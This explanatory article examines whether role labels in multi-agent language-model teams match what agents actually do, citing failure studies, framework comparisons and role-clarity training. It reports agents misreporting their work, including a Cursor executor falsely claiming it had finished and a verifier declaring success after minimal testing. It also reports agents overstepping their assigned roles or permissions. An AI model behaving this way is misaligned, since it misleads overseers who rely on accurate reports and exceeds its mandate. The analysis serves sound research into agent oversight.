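# Do role labels describe what agents in multi-agent AI systems actually do?

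## What does a role label claim about an agent?

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several language-model agents work on one task by exchanging messages or drafts. Designers commonly name the agents after jobs in a human team, such as planner, executor and reviewer. These names appear in the system's diagrams and logs, and often in the agents' instructions. They suggest that the agents divide the work and that an agent other than the one that wrote an answer has checked it. The names alone do not establish whether this is true of a given system.

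A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Used on its own, it reads a prompt and replies once. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), who survey research on such agents, describe a loop in which the model plans, acts (by calling a tool such as a search engine, for instance), takes in what comes back and adjusts, with a memory that carries over between steps. They write a single step as a product of two probabilities:

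π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) · π_exec(a | h, z)

Here h is the history, everything the agent has observed, thought and done so far. The model first produces reasoning, z, from h. It then produces an outward action, a, such as a tool call or a final answer, from both h and z.

In the formula, the role prompt (the text that tells an agent its role) is part of h. It changes the model's input but not its parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. So a planner and a reviewer that run on one model are the same program with different text to continue. Some designers use a different model for each role or train the agents separately, but a reader can't tell this from the role names.

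Liu and colleagues mention teams of manager, worker and critic. Planner-executor-reviewer teams are similar: the planner breaks the task down, the executor carries out the plan and the reviewer checks the result. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) built such a team for competition mathematics, with a single model playing all three agents. A run is one attempt by the team at one problem, with its full record of messages. The agents speak in a fixed order, and one pass through the three is a cycle. At the end of each cycle, the reviewer approves or declines the current answer. An approved answer goes to an outside evaluator that has the reference solution and returns either a pass, which ends the run, or a fail with a hint. If the reviewer declines, the agents begin another cycle, up to a limit of six. The reviewer's power to decide whether an answer goes to the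 evaluator is a submission gate, and it comes with the position even if the reviewer does no reviewing.

### Four things a label may mean

Someone who reads "reviewer" in a log could take the word as just a name that distinguishes one agent from another, or as shorthand for the agent's instructions. Yang and colleagues call these instructions a role contract and distinguish clauses that require something (the planner must decompose the problem) from clauses that forbid something (the planner must not state a final answer). The prohibitions make the arrangement a division of labour, since without them the planner might also solve the problem.

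A role label can also be read as a report of behaviour, for example that the reviewer agent checked the answer. Many readers probably go further and take it as a claim about contribution, that the answer is more trustworthy because a reviewer was there. None of these readings follows from the one before it, and each needs its own evidence. The name is in the configuration file and the contract is in the prompt. Establishing the behaviour requires reading the messages from actual runs. Contribution is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the reviewer.

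An invented example shows how the four differ. A team is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. Under its contract, the planner should write something like "count the multiples of 3, count the multiples of 5, subtract the numbers counted twice". Instead, it writes that there are 33 multiples of 3, 20 of 5 and 6 of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The executor replies that, following the plan, the answer is 47. The reviewer approves the answer without redoing any of the calculation.

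| Name | Role contract | Observed behaviour | Contribution to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Break the problem into steps; state no final answer | Solved the problem and stated 47 | The entire solution |
| Executor | Carry out the steps | Repeated 47 | Passed the answer along |
| Reviewer | Check the working; approve only a sound answer | Approved without checking | Let the answer out of the team |

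The final answer is correct. The three labels work as names and accurately summarise the agents' contracts, but none of them describes what its agent did. The planner overstepped by doing the executor's work, which left the executor with nothing to execute. Role fidelity, the extent to which an agent's behaviour fits its contract, is low for all three agents, and the final score does not reflect this.

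This does no harm on this question. But suppose that on a similar question the planner forgets to subtract the numbers it counted twice and gets 53. The executor repeats 53 and the reviewer approves it. The agents behave exactly as they did before, and neither the executor nor the reviewer has checked the answer, even though an overseer was relying on both to do so.

This case differs from what researchers call functional collapse, in which every agent states its own final answer, so that the team amounts to several solvers in a row. Here the reviewer states no answer of its own. Yang and colleagues measured functional collapse in the first cycle of each run and, with role prompts in place, found it in at most 12% of cases for any of their three models. Their measure would not count a team like the invented one, so a low rate of functional collapse does not show that agents are keeping to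 their contracts.

Observers also can't always see all the work an agent does. Many current models produce hidden reasoning before their visible message, so a reviewer that writes only "approved" may have redone the whole count in that reasoning. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the software saved a message's hidden reasoning only when the visible part was empty. As a result, for one model in the version of the team without role prompts, about three quarters of the messages lack their derivation in the saved record. This didn't affect the runs, because the agents passed on only visible text, but it limited what the researchers could later say about duplicated work.

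Yang and colleagues propose a test for whether a component of a team contributes to its performance. They call the component load-bearing if removing or altering it reproducibly makes the team perform worse when the number of model calls and the available information are held equal. These controls are important because removing a reviewer usually removes some model calls too, and may also keep other agents from learning about a failure. Accuracy could then drop because of the lost calls or information, even if the reviewer role itself contributed nothing.

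### What a part is for

Philosophers disagree about statements of the form "the function of this part is to do such-and-such", mostly when discussing organs such as hearts and kidneys. This disagreement is directly relevant to role labels, because "planner" and "reviewer" name functions.

Larry Wright's 1973 article "Functions" tied a thing's function to the reason it is there. Roughly, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z comes about as a result of X being there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is its function. The same formula covers tools and machines, where a designer's choice explains why the thing is there. Twenty years later, Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credited Wright's article with reorienting the whole debate and saw much of the later literature as refinement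 of Wright's idea. Wright's account favours the label given to the agent at the head of the invented team. The designer put the agent there to break problems down, so its function is to plan.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that functions in science help explain what a whole system can do, not why a part is present. One of his examples is an assembly line, which can turn out a product because each worker can perform a certain task and the tasks are organised in sequence. A worker does many things in a day, and the worker's function on the line is whichever of them figures in that explanation. On Cummins's definition, x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to ψ, if and only if x can φ in s and the analysis adequately accounts for the capacity to ψ partly in terms of x's capacity to φ. Let s be the invented team and ψ the production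 of correct answers to counting problems. A correct explanation of how the team arrived at 47 includes the first agent's capacity to solve the problem but not its capacity to make plans. On this account, the agent functions as a solver, and the label "planner" is false.

So a role label can, without contradiction, be true in Wright's sense, which concerns why the agent is on the team, and false in Cummins's, which concerns what produces the team's results. Readers go wrong when they understand the label in Wright's sense but rely on it in Cummins's.

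A defender of the label might reply that Wright's formula requires that X does Z, and this planner did no planning. One could answer by looking at planners across many runs, some of which presumably do plan. Cummins argued that a part's actually doing its job does not help to cause its presence in a designed object. At most, the designer's belief that it will do the job has that effect. If he is right, a label that is true in Wright's sense reflects what someone expected when they built the system. His own 1975 account also set designers' intentions aside, partly because the real and intended functions of some systems, such as complex computers, may well diverge.

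Being able to do a job is not enough to have it as a function. Cummins points out that something may be capable of pumping and never function as a pump. The same distinction applies to teams of agents. A strong model can very likely write a decent plan on request, but that ability doesn't establish that an agent labeled "planner" functions as the planner in its team.

Load-bearing is a stricter standard than function in Cummins's sense, because an agent may still be doing its job even if removing it changes nothing. Cummins argued against defining functions through necessary conditions by pointing out that a left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood even though the right kidney would normally suffice. Similarly, if two reviewers catch the same errors, each functions as a reviewer, although either could be removed as long as the other remains. An engineer who wants to save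 model calls will care about the stricter standard, but an overseer may want the redundancy.

Cummins held that functional analysis is worthwhile to the degree that the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it. An assembly line easily meets this standard, because no single worker can build the car. A team of agents hardly meets it if they all run on one model that can solve the problem alone. Yang and colleagues make a related observation about their own team, that solving the problem in the planner's role brings in no different underlying capability. It is a strain to describe such a team in terms of functions, even when every agent follows its contract. The labels would have more to describe if the agents had different tools, or if each saw information that the others did not.

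### An old warning about names

The suspicion that programs do less than their names suggest is about fifty years old. In April 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" in the newsletter of a professional group for AI researchers. The paper mocks three bad habits of the field, which McDermott admitted to having himself (Paine, 2009, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*). One is the "wishful mnemonic". In Paine's summary, McDermott complained that researchers named parts of their programs after what they wanted the program to do rather than what it did.

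Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's warning that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead, then seeing whether the researcher could convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit in later descriptions of machines as reading or having goals, and in tests named after the skills their makers hope to measure. She argues that such words mislead the public and the press, and can also unconsciously influence how experts think about their own systems, even when engineers intend them only as shorthand.

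Role labels fit the pattern, but the doubt they raise is about division of labour rather than ability. McDermott criticized names for abilities that a program lacked. A present-day model called "planner" may plan well when needed, but it is uncertain from the name whether that agent does the team's planning and whether the planning stays with it.

The other difference, which affects the remedy, is that a role label usually stands in the prompt, where the model reads it. In 1976 a programmer could rename UNDERSTAND to G0034 and the program would run exactly as before, because an identifier is only a tag for people who read the code. Renaming "reviewer" to "agent 3" in a prompt changes the input and may change the output, so the renamed team is a slightly different system. In one version of their team, Yang and colleagues gave all three agents the same generic prompt, varying only a slot number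 from first to third. This removes the contract as well as the name, so any change in behaviour could come from either. A closer equivalent of McDermott's exercise would leave the prompts alone and remove the names from the finished record. If readers of the anonymous messages cannot tell which agent was the planner, they were relying on the label to identify it.

### Roles with rules behind them

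Researchers built multi-agent systems long before language models, and some defined roles more formally than a prompt does. Yang and colleagues review three of these organisational models. In all three, a role exists independently of the agent that occupies it, much as a club has the office of treasurer even when the post is vacant.

Moise+ describes an organisation in three parts. The structural part covers the roles and the relations between them, the functional part covers the goals and how to break them down, and the deontic part covers what the holder of each role may or must do. In OperA, an agent that takes up a role enters into an explicit social contract. Electronic institutions keep their norms outside the agents. A designer can enforce such a norm by regimenting it, which means making it impossible to break, or by attaching a sanction, so that an agent can break the norm but is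 penalised for it. For example, online auction software could regiment a closing time by refusing late bids, or enforce it with a sanction by accepting late bids and fining the bidders.

Yang and colleagues call the role prompt a "degenerate case". It contains the functional and deontic clauses in prose but nothing to enforce them. Developers train models to follow instructions, and models often do, but the prompt itself cannot make an agent keep to its role. If the planner in the invented team states an answer that its contract forbids, the message still goes to the executor and no penalty follows, unless a designer has added a separate check. The log records the message under "planner" like any other.

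## How do designers give agents roles?

In many agent teams, a role consists only of a prompt, but designers can attach other things to the role name. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), defines an agent's role capability as its competencies, the actions it can take and the information it can observe. A prompt can describe all three, but only the software around the model can set firm limits on actions and information. The table lists eight things that a designer can attach to a role name. In the table, "disregard" means that nothing outside the model prevents it from ignoring the item, not that models usually do so.

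| What the designer attaches | Example | Can the model disregard it? |
|---|---|---|
| Job title or persona | "You are a senior code reviewer" | Yes |
| Duties and prohibitions | "Do not state a final answer" | Yes |
| Message format | A verdict, then a reason | Yes, unless software rejects or prevents other formats |
| Place in the turn order | Third to speak | No, if software calls the agents in order; yes, if the agents hand over the work themselves |
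| Tools and permissions | May run tests, may not edit files | It cannot use a tool it lacks, but it can leave a tool unused |
| View of the shared record | Sees the answer without the working | It cannot read what the software leaves out, but it can overlook what is there |
| Right to decide | A submission gate | Its decision takes effect, whether or not it has checked anything |
| Separate model weights | A stronger model for the planner | No |

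Software is better at preventing an agent from doing something than at making it do something. A designer can stop a reviewer agent from editing code by withholding the editing tool, but no permission setting will make the agent read the code.

A designer can sometimes avoid this problem by making the duty a fixed step in the program instead of leaving it to the agent. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tested two instructions on an agent that ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and could look up prices with a tool. When the instruction offered the tool as an option, the agent never called it and produced no valid plan. When the instruction named the tool as the way to obtain prices, the agent called it and finished the task. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, called the tool under both instructions.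 If the program itself calls the tool, the call happens regardless of the wording or the model.

It can be hard to tell from a system's description whether its agents have separate weights. Qi and colleagues call a team homogeneous if its agents run on one model and differ mainly in their prompts. One of their examples is CAMEL, in which an "AI User" and an "AI Assistant" built on the same model talk to each other. Their heterogeneous teams include those that use different models and those whose designers have given the agents specialised responsibilities. So a reader who learns only that a team is heterogeneous can't tell whether the planner and the reviewer are different models.

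### Who decides what happens next

LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks, software libraries for building teams of agents. In LangGraph, a developer defines a graph whose nodes are agents or other pieces of software and whose edges determine where the work can go next. In CrewAI, a developer writes a description of each agent's role and goal, and the agents can delegate work to one another. Orogat and colleagues classify frameworks by who controls the order of work. LangGraph developers set the order before the run begins, while CrewAI agents decide it during the run. In a third group, built for simulations, a shared environment controls the order. Agents act on the environment, which passes the consequences back to them, instead of contacting each other directly.

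To compare these arrangements, the researchers asked three versions of a team to plan a four-day trip from Boston to New York for $500. Each version had agents called Planner, Flight, Hotel and Budget, and used the same model (gpt-4o-mini again), a web search tool and a calculator. The researchers wrote their own minimal simulation for the third version.

| Version | Who controls the order of work | Model calls | Tokens read / written |
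|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The developer | 4 | 138 / 45 |
| CrewAI | The agents | 7 | 2,677 / 463 |
| Minimal simulation | The environment | 4 | 296 / 204 |

The LangGraph version made four calls because each agent ran once. CrewAI attaches tools to agents, so the Flight, Hotel and Budget agents each needed a second call to process their tool's output, bringing the total to seven. The researchers had made LangGraph's tools separate steps in the graph, which needed no extra model calls. LangGraph also lets developers attach tools to agents, and a version built that way would presumably have needed more than four calls. The gap, which comes from a single small task, therefore reflects where the tools were placed at least as much as the choice between a graph and textual roles.

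The CrewAI and LangGraph teams had the same role labels, but only CrewAI's Planner could direct the other agents. It delegated to the other three while the team was working. In LangGraph, the developer had already decided which agents would act and in what order, and the Planner could not change this. Orogat and colleagues remark that in LangGraph the graph itself is the plan.

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor fall outside this classification. Each vendor supplies a fixed loop for software work, and developers can define extra agents only where the loop supports them.

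### Where the names come from

Many role names come from human workplaces. MetaGPT, a system for writing software, has agents called Product Manager, Architect and Engineer. ChatDev, which also writes software, divides requirements analysis, coding and testing among specialised agents that talk to one another. Liu and colleagues find the same practice in other fields. Systems for finance have analysts, risk managers, traders and compliance officers, and one for legal advice has a receptionist, lawyers, a secretary and a boss. A system for composing music may have a conductor, with other agents for melody, harmony and rhythm.

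Behind these titles Liu and colleagues see five generic roles:

- a leader or coordinator, who sets goals, divides up the task and settles conflicts;
- a worker or executor, who carries out concrete actions such as running code;
- a critic or evaluator, who checks the output;
- a memory keeper, who maintains what the team has learned;
- a communication facilitator, who manages how the agents exchange messages.

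The planner in a planner-executor-reviewer team does part of the leader's job. The boundaries between the roles in the list are loose, though. Liu and colleagues write that in well-designed systems an executor can refine its assigned task when it learns something new. Under a strict contract, this might count as overstepping because it revises the plan. Whether an executor is keeping to its role therefore depends on its team's contract, not on a generic definition of "executor".

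Teams also differ in when agents receive their roles. In static allocation, a person assigns the roles before the run, usually by writing a prompt for each one, as in ChatDev. In dynamic allocation, agents choose or change roles during the run. AgentVerse, for example, assembles a team to suit the task. Qi and colleagues' survey classifies AutoAgents as dynamic because its agents choose roles from a pool, whereas Liu and colleagues' survey places it among hand-made pipelines that pass work from one agent to the next.

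In some systems, a model designs the whole team. MAS-GPT, for example, is a language model trained to write the code for a new multi-agent system in response to each query. When a model chooses an agent's label, the label doesn't record what a human designer expected of that particular agent, and an overseer may first see it in the log of the run.

People who study a system from outside also name its agents' roles. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has a guide to identifying threats in multi-agent systems. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose additions to it in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. To describe agents in different frameworks, including AutoGen and BabyAGI, they use the common terms planner, executor, verifier and refiner, while acknowledging that the frameworks don't explicitly define these roles. Such names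 are closer to functions in Cummins's sense, because analysts use them to describe what they think an agent contributes to the system.

Their scheme also splits what many teams would call a reviewer into a verifier, which only evaluates other agents' output, and a refiner, which changes it. One threat they describe is a verifier that inherits permissions from another part of the system and begins to execute tasks. An overseer who assumed that a verifier only evaluates would not look for this.

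### Roles that developers added and dropped

Cursor's developers tried several sets of roles during one project, in which hundreds of agents wrote a web browser from scratch. When Fortune (2026) covered the experiment in January, the agents included planners, workers and judges. At first, the agents had no roles. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file, locking it so that no two agents could take the same task. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for locks. A version without locks worked better, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts.

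Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes in more detail what Cursor tried next. Cursor introduced a planner to set out the approach and an executor to make sure it was carried out. The executor could give tasks to workers, and when it had finished, a judge decided whether another round was necessary. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the team could go no faster than its slowest worker, and it was hard to adjust a plan made entirely in advance. Cursor therefore removed the planner and had the executor do the planning. It also removed the judge, since the agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion.

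The executor now had nine jobs by Lin's list, from planning and research to merging code and judging whether the work was done. It began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and falsely report that it had finished. Lin attributes this to the executor having too many roles at once. Removing the judge, which had decided whether the work was complete, may also have contributed. Cursor changed several things together, so it's impossible to tell from the account which explanation is right.

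In the final design, a planner is responsible for the whole goal, breaks it into tasks and writes no code. It can create subplanners for parts of the project. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, without knowing about the rest of the system, and returns a report that includes any concerns and departures from the task. Cursor also abandoned an integrator, an agent meant to control quality and merge the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for that one agent. Lin reports that workers could already resolve conflicts between their changes.

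So removing a role did not always remove its duties. Planning and judging moved to the executor, and merging moved to the workers. A reader who compared only the agents' names before and after each change could conclude that the system had become simpler and miss that some agents had taken on extra jobs.

Lin also found that constraints such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish. Asking for "many tasks" tended to produce only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 led to much more ambitious behaviour. These are a company's observations about its own system, and Lin doesn't report tests that change one role at a time, so they are good evidence of why Cursor chose its roles but weaker evidence of what each role contributed.

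Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises against dividing work by job title. Its January 2026 post, *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, describes an experiment in which a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The post gives the experiment one sentence and no figures. It attributes the result to information lost at each handoff between agents. The tester doesn't have the implementer's reasons for its decisions, and the reviewer hasn't seen the alternatives the implementer tried. Anthropic recommends dividing work by context, meaning the information each agent needs. An agent that builds a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the relevant information. Separate agents can research Asian and European markets, because neither needs the other's material.

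Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, argues that splitting work among agents makes it harder to give each one the context it needs, according to LangChain's *Harrison's In the Loop*. Anthropic writes in *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) that it has seen teams choose arrangements because they sound sophisticated, and it recommends starting with the simplest one that could work.

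Cursor and Anthropic agree more about dividing work between agents than Cursor's role names, "planner" and "worker", suggest. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, which covers a later version of the system, reports that Cursor sees the split primarily as a solution to a context problem. A planner can concentrate on the goal and a worker on its task, while a lone agent would have to keep track of both. The companies still disagree somewhat, because Anthropic warns against separating the planning and implementation of a single feature. A web browser is a much larger project, so the benefit of smaller contexts may outweigh what the agents lose in handing over work.

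### Why designers divide the work

A model's responses can get worse as its context fills with irrelevant material, so designers use separate agents to keep each agent's context small. Anthropic describes a customer-support agent that must check an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history might take up more than 2,000 tokens. If a second agent reads it and returns a summary, the support agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. Designers divide tools and instructions among agents for similar reasons. Anthropic reports that agents with 20 or more tools often have trouble choosing the right one, and that a single agent may have trouble following instructions to be both patient with customers and strict about code.

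Agents with small contexts can duplicate each other's work. In Cursor's later system, two planners that didn't know about each other would sometimes build the same thing in different ways, which Cursor calls "split-brain design". The Decoder reports that Cursor addressed this by having agents record their decisions in shared documents.

Several agents can also work at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which one agent plans the research and creates others to search in parallel. Anthropic's later advice is to expect more thorough results from parallel work, but not necessarily faster ones. Teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task and often take longer overall.

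Cursor also found that separating planners from workers can save money, because the workers can use a cheaper model. In the experiment that The Decoder covers, Cursor's agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from the manual. The run cost $5,153 with Claude Opus 4.8 as both planner and worker, but $1,339 with Opus as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker. Both versions eventually passed the full set of tests.

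Checking work is perhaps the most intuitive reason to add an agent. Anthropic advises against dividing work by type but makes an exception for checking, because a verifier can test a finished product without knowing how another agent made it. The verifier needs clear criteria and suitable tools, and even then it may run one or two tests and declare success. Anthropic therefore recommends explicitly telling it to run every test, so the prompt again defines the agent's duty. Anthropic also observes that more capable lead agents can increasingly evaluate the work themselves.

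Cursor called three agents reviewers but gave each one different information. One received the worker's full transcript, another only the output, and a third only the codebase. None of them caught everything, but they were more reliable together because each saw something different.

Designers also want people to be able to understand the system. Liu and colleagues count interpretability among the advantages of hand-made pipelines with fixed roles, though they add that such pipelines adapt poorly to ambiguous tasks. Agents called "agent 1" and "agent 2" could still have smaller contexts, work in parallel and cost less, but readability depends on the names, and it helps an overseer only if they are accurate. People may also understand less of the system than they think. The CrewAI trip-planning team is easy to picture as an office in which a planner gives work to three specialists, but Orogat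 and colleagues could not retrieve the prompts CrewAI used for that delegation. For those steps, they could record only the task descriptions and the total number of tokens.

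## Do agents keep to the roles they are given?

Researchers check whether agents keep to their roles by reading the records of runs and deciding which messages break the role contract. They report departure rates from 1.5% to 90%. Agents behave very differently from one system to another, but much of this range comes from differences in what each group counted.

### A catalogue of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, on more than 200 tasks. Six expert annotators read the records without a preset list of failures, named what had gone wrong, and revised the definitions when they disagreed. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The annotators eventually reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and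 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's NeurIPS version comes with a larger collection of more than 1,600 annotated records.

One of the 14 failures is "disobey role specification", in which an agent fails to keep to the responsibilities and constraints of its role, which may lead it to behave like another agent. The definition covers both a reviewer that skips its review and one that writes a new answer. An earlier paper, CAMEL (2023), described "role flipping", in which the system's "AI Assistant" starts to give instructions to its "AI User".

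Disobeying the role specification accounts for 1.5% of the failures in MAST. This is a share of all failure labels, since the shares of the 14 kinds add up to about 100%. We can't infer from it how many runs contain this failure, because a single run can have several kinds of failure.

Other figures from MAST are easy to misread as rates of role failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a 41.77% share for MAST's "Specification Issues" category, apparently from an earlier edition. That category includes agents disobeying their roles, but most of it is other problems, such as agents repeating finished steps.

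Cemri and colleagues also counted affected runs for some combinations of model and framework. With CodeLlama-7B, a small model for writing code, they found the role failure in 45 of 100 ChatDev runs and 12 of 100 MetaGPT runs. With the larger Qwen-32B, the counts were 4 and 1. So a kind of failure that makes up 1.5% of the labels can still affect nearly half the runs for a particular model and framework.

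Failures to follow a role may be worth fixing even though they are rare. When Cemri and colleagues improved the role specifications in ChatDev, its success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points. That is much more than one would expect from fixing a problem that makes up 1.5% of failures, although the new instructions may also have helped the agents in other ways.

The share of failures that involve roles also depends on which other types of failure are counted. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) lists 65 types, drawn from research papers and from problems that developers reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By its mapping, 63% of the GitHub cases belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. If annotators added such cases to the total, the share of role failures would shrink even if agents behaved the same. MAST distinguishes more finely between the ways agents coordinate, though, so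 it is the better list for this purpose.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) builds a separate list of failure types for each system from that system's records. The method produced 13 kinds of role-specific failure for a team with distinct roles. It produced none for a simple pair of solver and verifier, because it creates such entries only where it finds differentiated roles. The lack of role failures in the second list therefore doesn't show whether the verifier actually checks the solver's work.

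Agreement may also be lower when other people apply the categories. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds sorted failures into four broad categories derived from MAST. Even after practising on examples, they reached a kappa of 0.62 for the main category. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier, higher kappa, because the records and the version of kappa were different, but it is a reason to treat small differences between failure shares with caution.

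### Overstepping in ChatDev

ChatDev imitates a software company. Before any agent writes code, a CEO agent and a CPO (chief product officer) agent discuss what the product should be. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, report that most overstepping of roles in ChatDev happens in this discussion. They tested ChatDev on 500 software-development tasks from SWE-Dev, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 46.4% of tasks with Qwen and 43.4% with Llama, an agent overstepped its role at least once in ten turns.

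The count relies on a marker, the word INFO in angle brackets, that agents write when they announce a decision and end the discussion. Zhou and colleagues don't specify which uses of the marker are violations. They report a strict rate, based only on the correctly written marker, and a loose rate, which also includes the word without its brackets. The loose rate is 44.6% for Llama, close to the strict rate, but 67.0% for Qwen, which differs from its strict rate by about 20 points. The count is also narrow, since it would presumably miss a CPO that made every product decision on the CEO's behalf if the marker appeared where it should.

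A yes-or-no count of this kind is hard to use directly in training, so Zhou and colleagues devised a second measure, role clarity, that works by comparing texts. They turn each role description into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and do the same with everything each agent wrote. Texts with related content tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings expresses their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The calculation then goes as follows:

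1. For every pair of agents i and j, compute s_ij, the cosine similarity between what agent i wrote and the role description of agent j.
2. Apply a softmax to each row of these similarities: p_ij = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ). This turns the row into positive shares that add up to 1. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how much the softmax exaggerates differences.
3. Subtract the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere: M = P − I. This M is the role clarity matrix. It would contain only zeros if each agent's text matched its own role description and no other.
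4. Compute the Frobenius norm of M, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and convert it into a score: C = 1 / (1 + ‖M‖).

Suppose a team has a planner and an executor, and after the softmax the planner's row is (0.7, 0.3) and the executor's is (0.2, 0.8). In the planner's row, 70% falls on the planner's description and 30% on the executor's. Subtracting the identity matrix leaves (−0.3, 0.3) and (0.2, −0.2). The squares of these entries add up to 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26, so the norm is √0.26 = 0.51 and the score is 1 / (1 + 0.51) = 0.66.

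For a team of two, the score can't fall to zero. If both agents' texts fit both descriptions equally well, every entry of P is 0.5, the norm is 1 and the score is 0.5. If the agents swapped roles completely, the norm would be 2 and the score 0.33. Before training, Qwen scored 0.53 and Llama 0.50. Assuming the matrix covers only the CEO and the CPO, these scores mean that the measure barely distinguished one agent's texts from the other's.

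The scores also depend on the temperature. If an agent's text has a similarity of 0.8 to its own role and 0.6 to the other, its row is (0.55, 0.45) at a temperature of 1 but (0.88, 0.12) at 0.1. Scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same temperature and embedding model.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the two agents. They ran ChatDev many times with Qwen, kept only the runs in which both agents had followed their roles and the required format, and used these as examples. The training method, LoRA, leaves the original weights of a model alone and adjusts a small set of additional ones. Alongside the usual aim of reproducing the example texts, they added a penalty for low role clarity:

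L = L_text + λ · L_clarity, where L_clarity = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_ii

Here n is the number of agents and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is small when each agent's row is concentrated on its own role. To test the penalty's effect, the researchers also trained the agents on the same examples without it.

| | Qwen: overstepping | Qwen: clarity score | Llama: overstepping | Llama: clarity score |
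|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.53 | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Trained on the examples only | 10.6% | 0.52 | 0.0% | 0.53 |
| Trained with the clarity penalty | 8.4% | 0.91 | 0.2% | 0.85 |

Overstepping fell steeply, mainly because the models were shown examples of agents that had kept to their roles. With the penalty, the rate fell to 8.4% for Qwen and 0.2% for Llama, but the penalty accounts for only about 2 percentage points of Qwen's improvement and none of Llama's.

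The software improved less than the agents' behaviour did. On a separate set of software requests, SRDD, Zhou and colleagues report that task success rose from 0.677 to 0.691 with Qwen and from 0.617 to 0.676 with Llama. Task success is the average of three measurements: how much of the code is free of placeholders such as "TODO", whether it compiles, and how closely its embedding matches that of the request. None of these tests whether the program does what the user wanted. With Qwen, the share of programs that compiled fell from 97.1% to 95.6%.

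On these requests, Qwen's overstepping fell from 81.3% to 15.5% and its quality rose by 1.4 points, so overstepping by the CEO and the CPO can't have lowered the quality of its team's software much on this measure. Llama's overstepping fell by 62 points and its quality rose by almost 6. Even these gains might not come from better role-keeping, because training on examples of orderly discussions could improve the software in other ways. Comparing these agents on SRDD with agents trained on equally good discussions in which someone overstepped would help to separate the two explanations.

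### Does similar wording mean similar work?

The clarity score in the table does not seem to track whether agents keep to their roles. Both versions of the training improved behaviour, but the score rose only in the version that rewarded a higher score. Training on the examples alone hardly changed the score, even though it almost eliminated overstepping.

The way the embeddings are made may explain this. During training, the embeddings of the role descriptions come from the original model, while those of the agents' texts come from the model being trained. The penalty can therefore fall either because an agent writes different things or because the model gives the same text an embedding closer to that of the right role description. An embedding model that took no part in the training could show how much of the rise is due to each, since it would give unchanged text the same score as before.

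Even a fixed embedding model would mostly capture what a text is about. The reviewer in the invented team from the beginning could write "I have checked each step of the working and the answer is sound" without checking anything, and its message would closely resemble a reviewer's role description. A reviewer that redid the count and wrote only "33 + 20 − 6 = 47, not 53" would have done its job, but its message might look more like an executor's.

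The measure can also miss broken prohibitions. A planner's contract that forbids final answers has to mention them, so a planner that states one could be measured as closer to its role description. And because the measure averages over everything an agent wrote, one forbidden sentence in a long and otherwise proper discussion would barely change the result, even if that sentence settled the answer.

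A low role clarity score can help an overseer notice that two agents have become indistinguishable. If a planner and a reviewer write texts that fit both role descriptions equally well, the overseer has a reason to read the texts. A high score doesn't establish that the agents are doing different work or show what either one contributes to the result.

### Advocates that change sides

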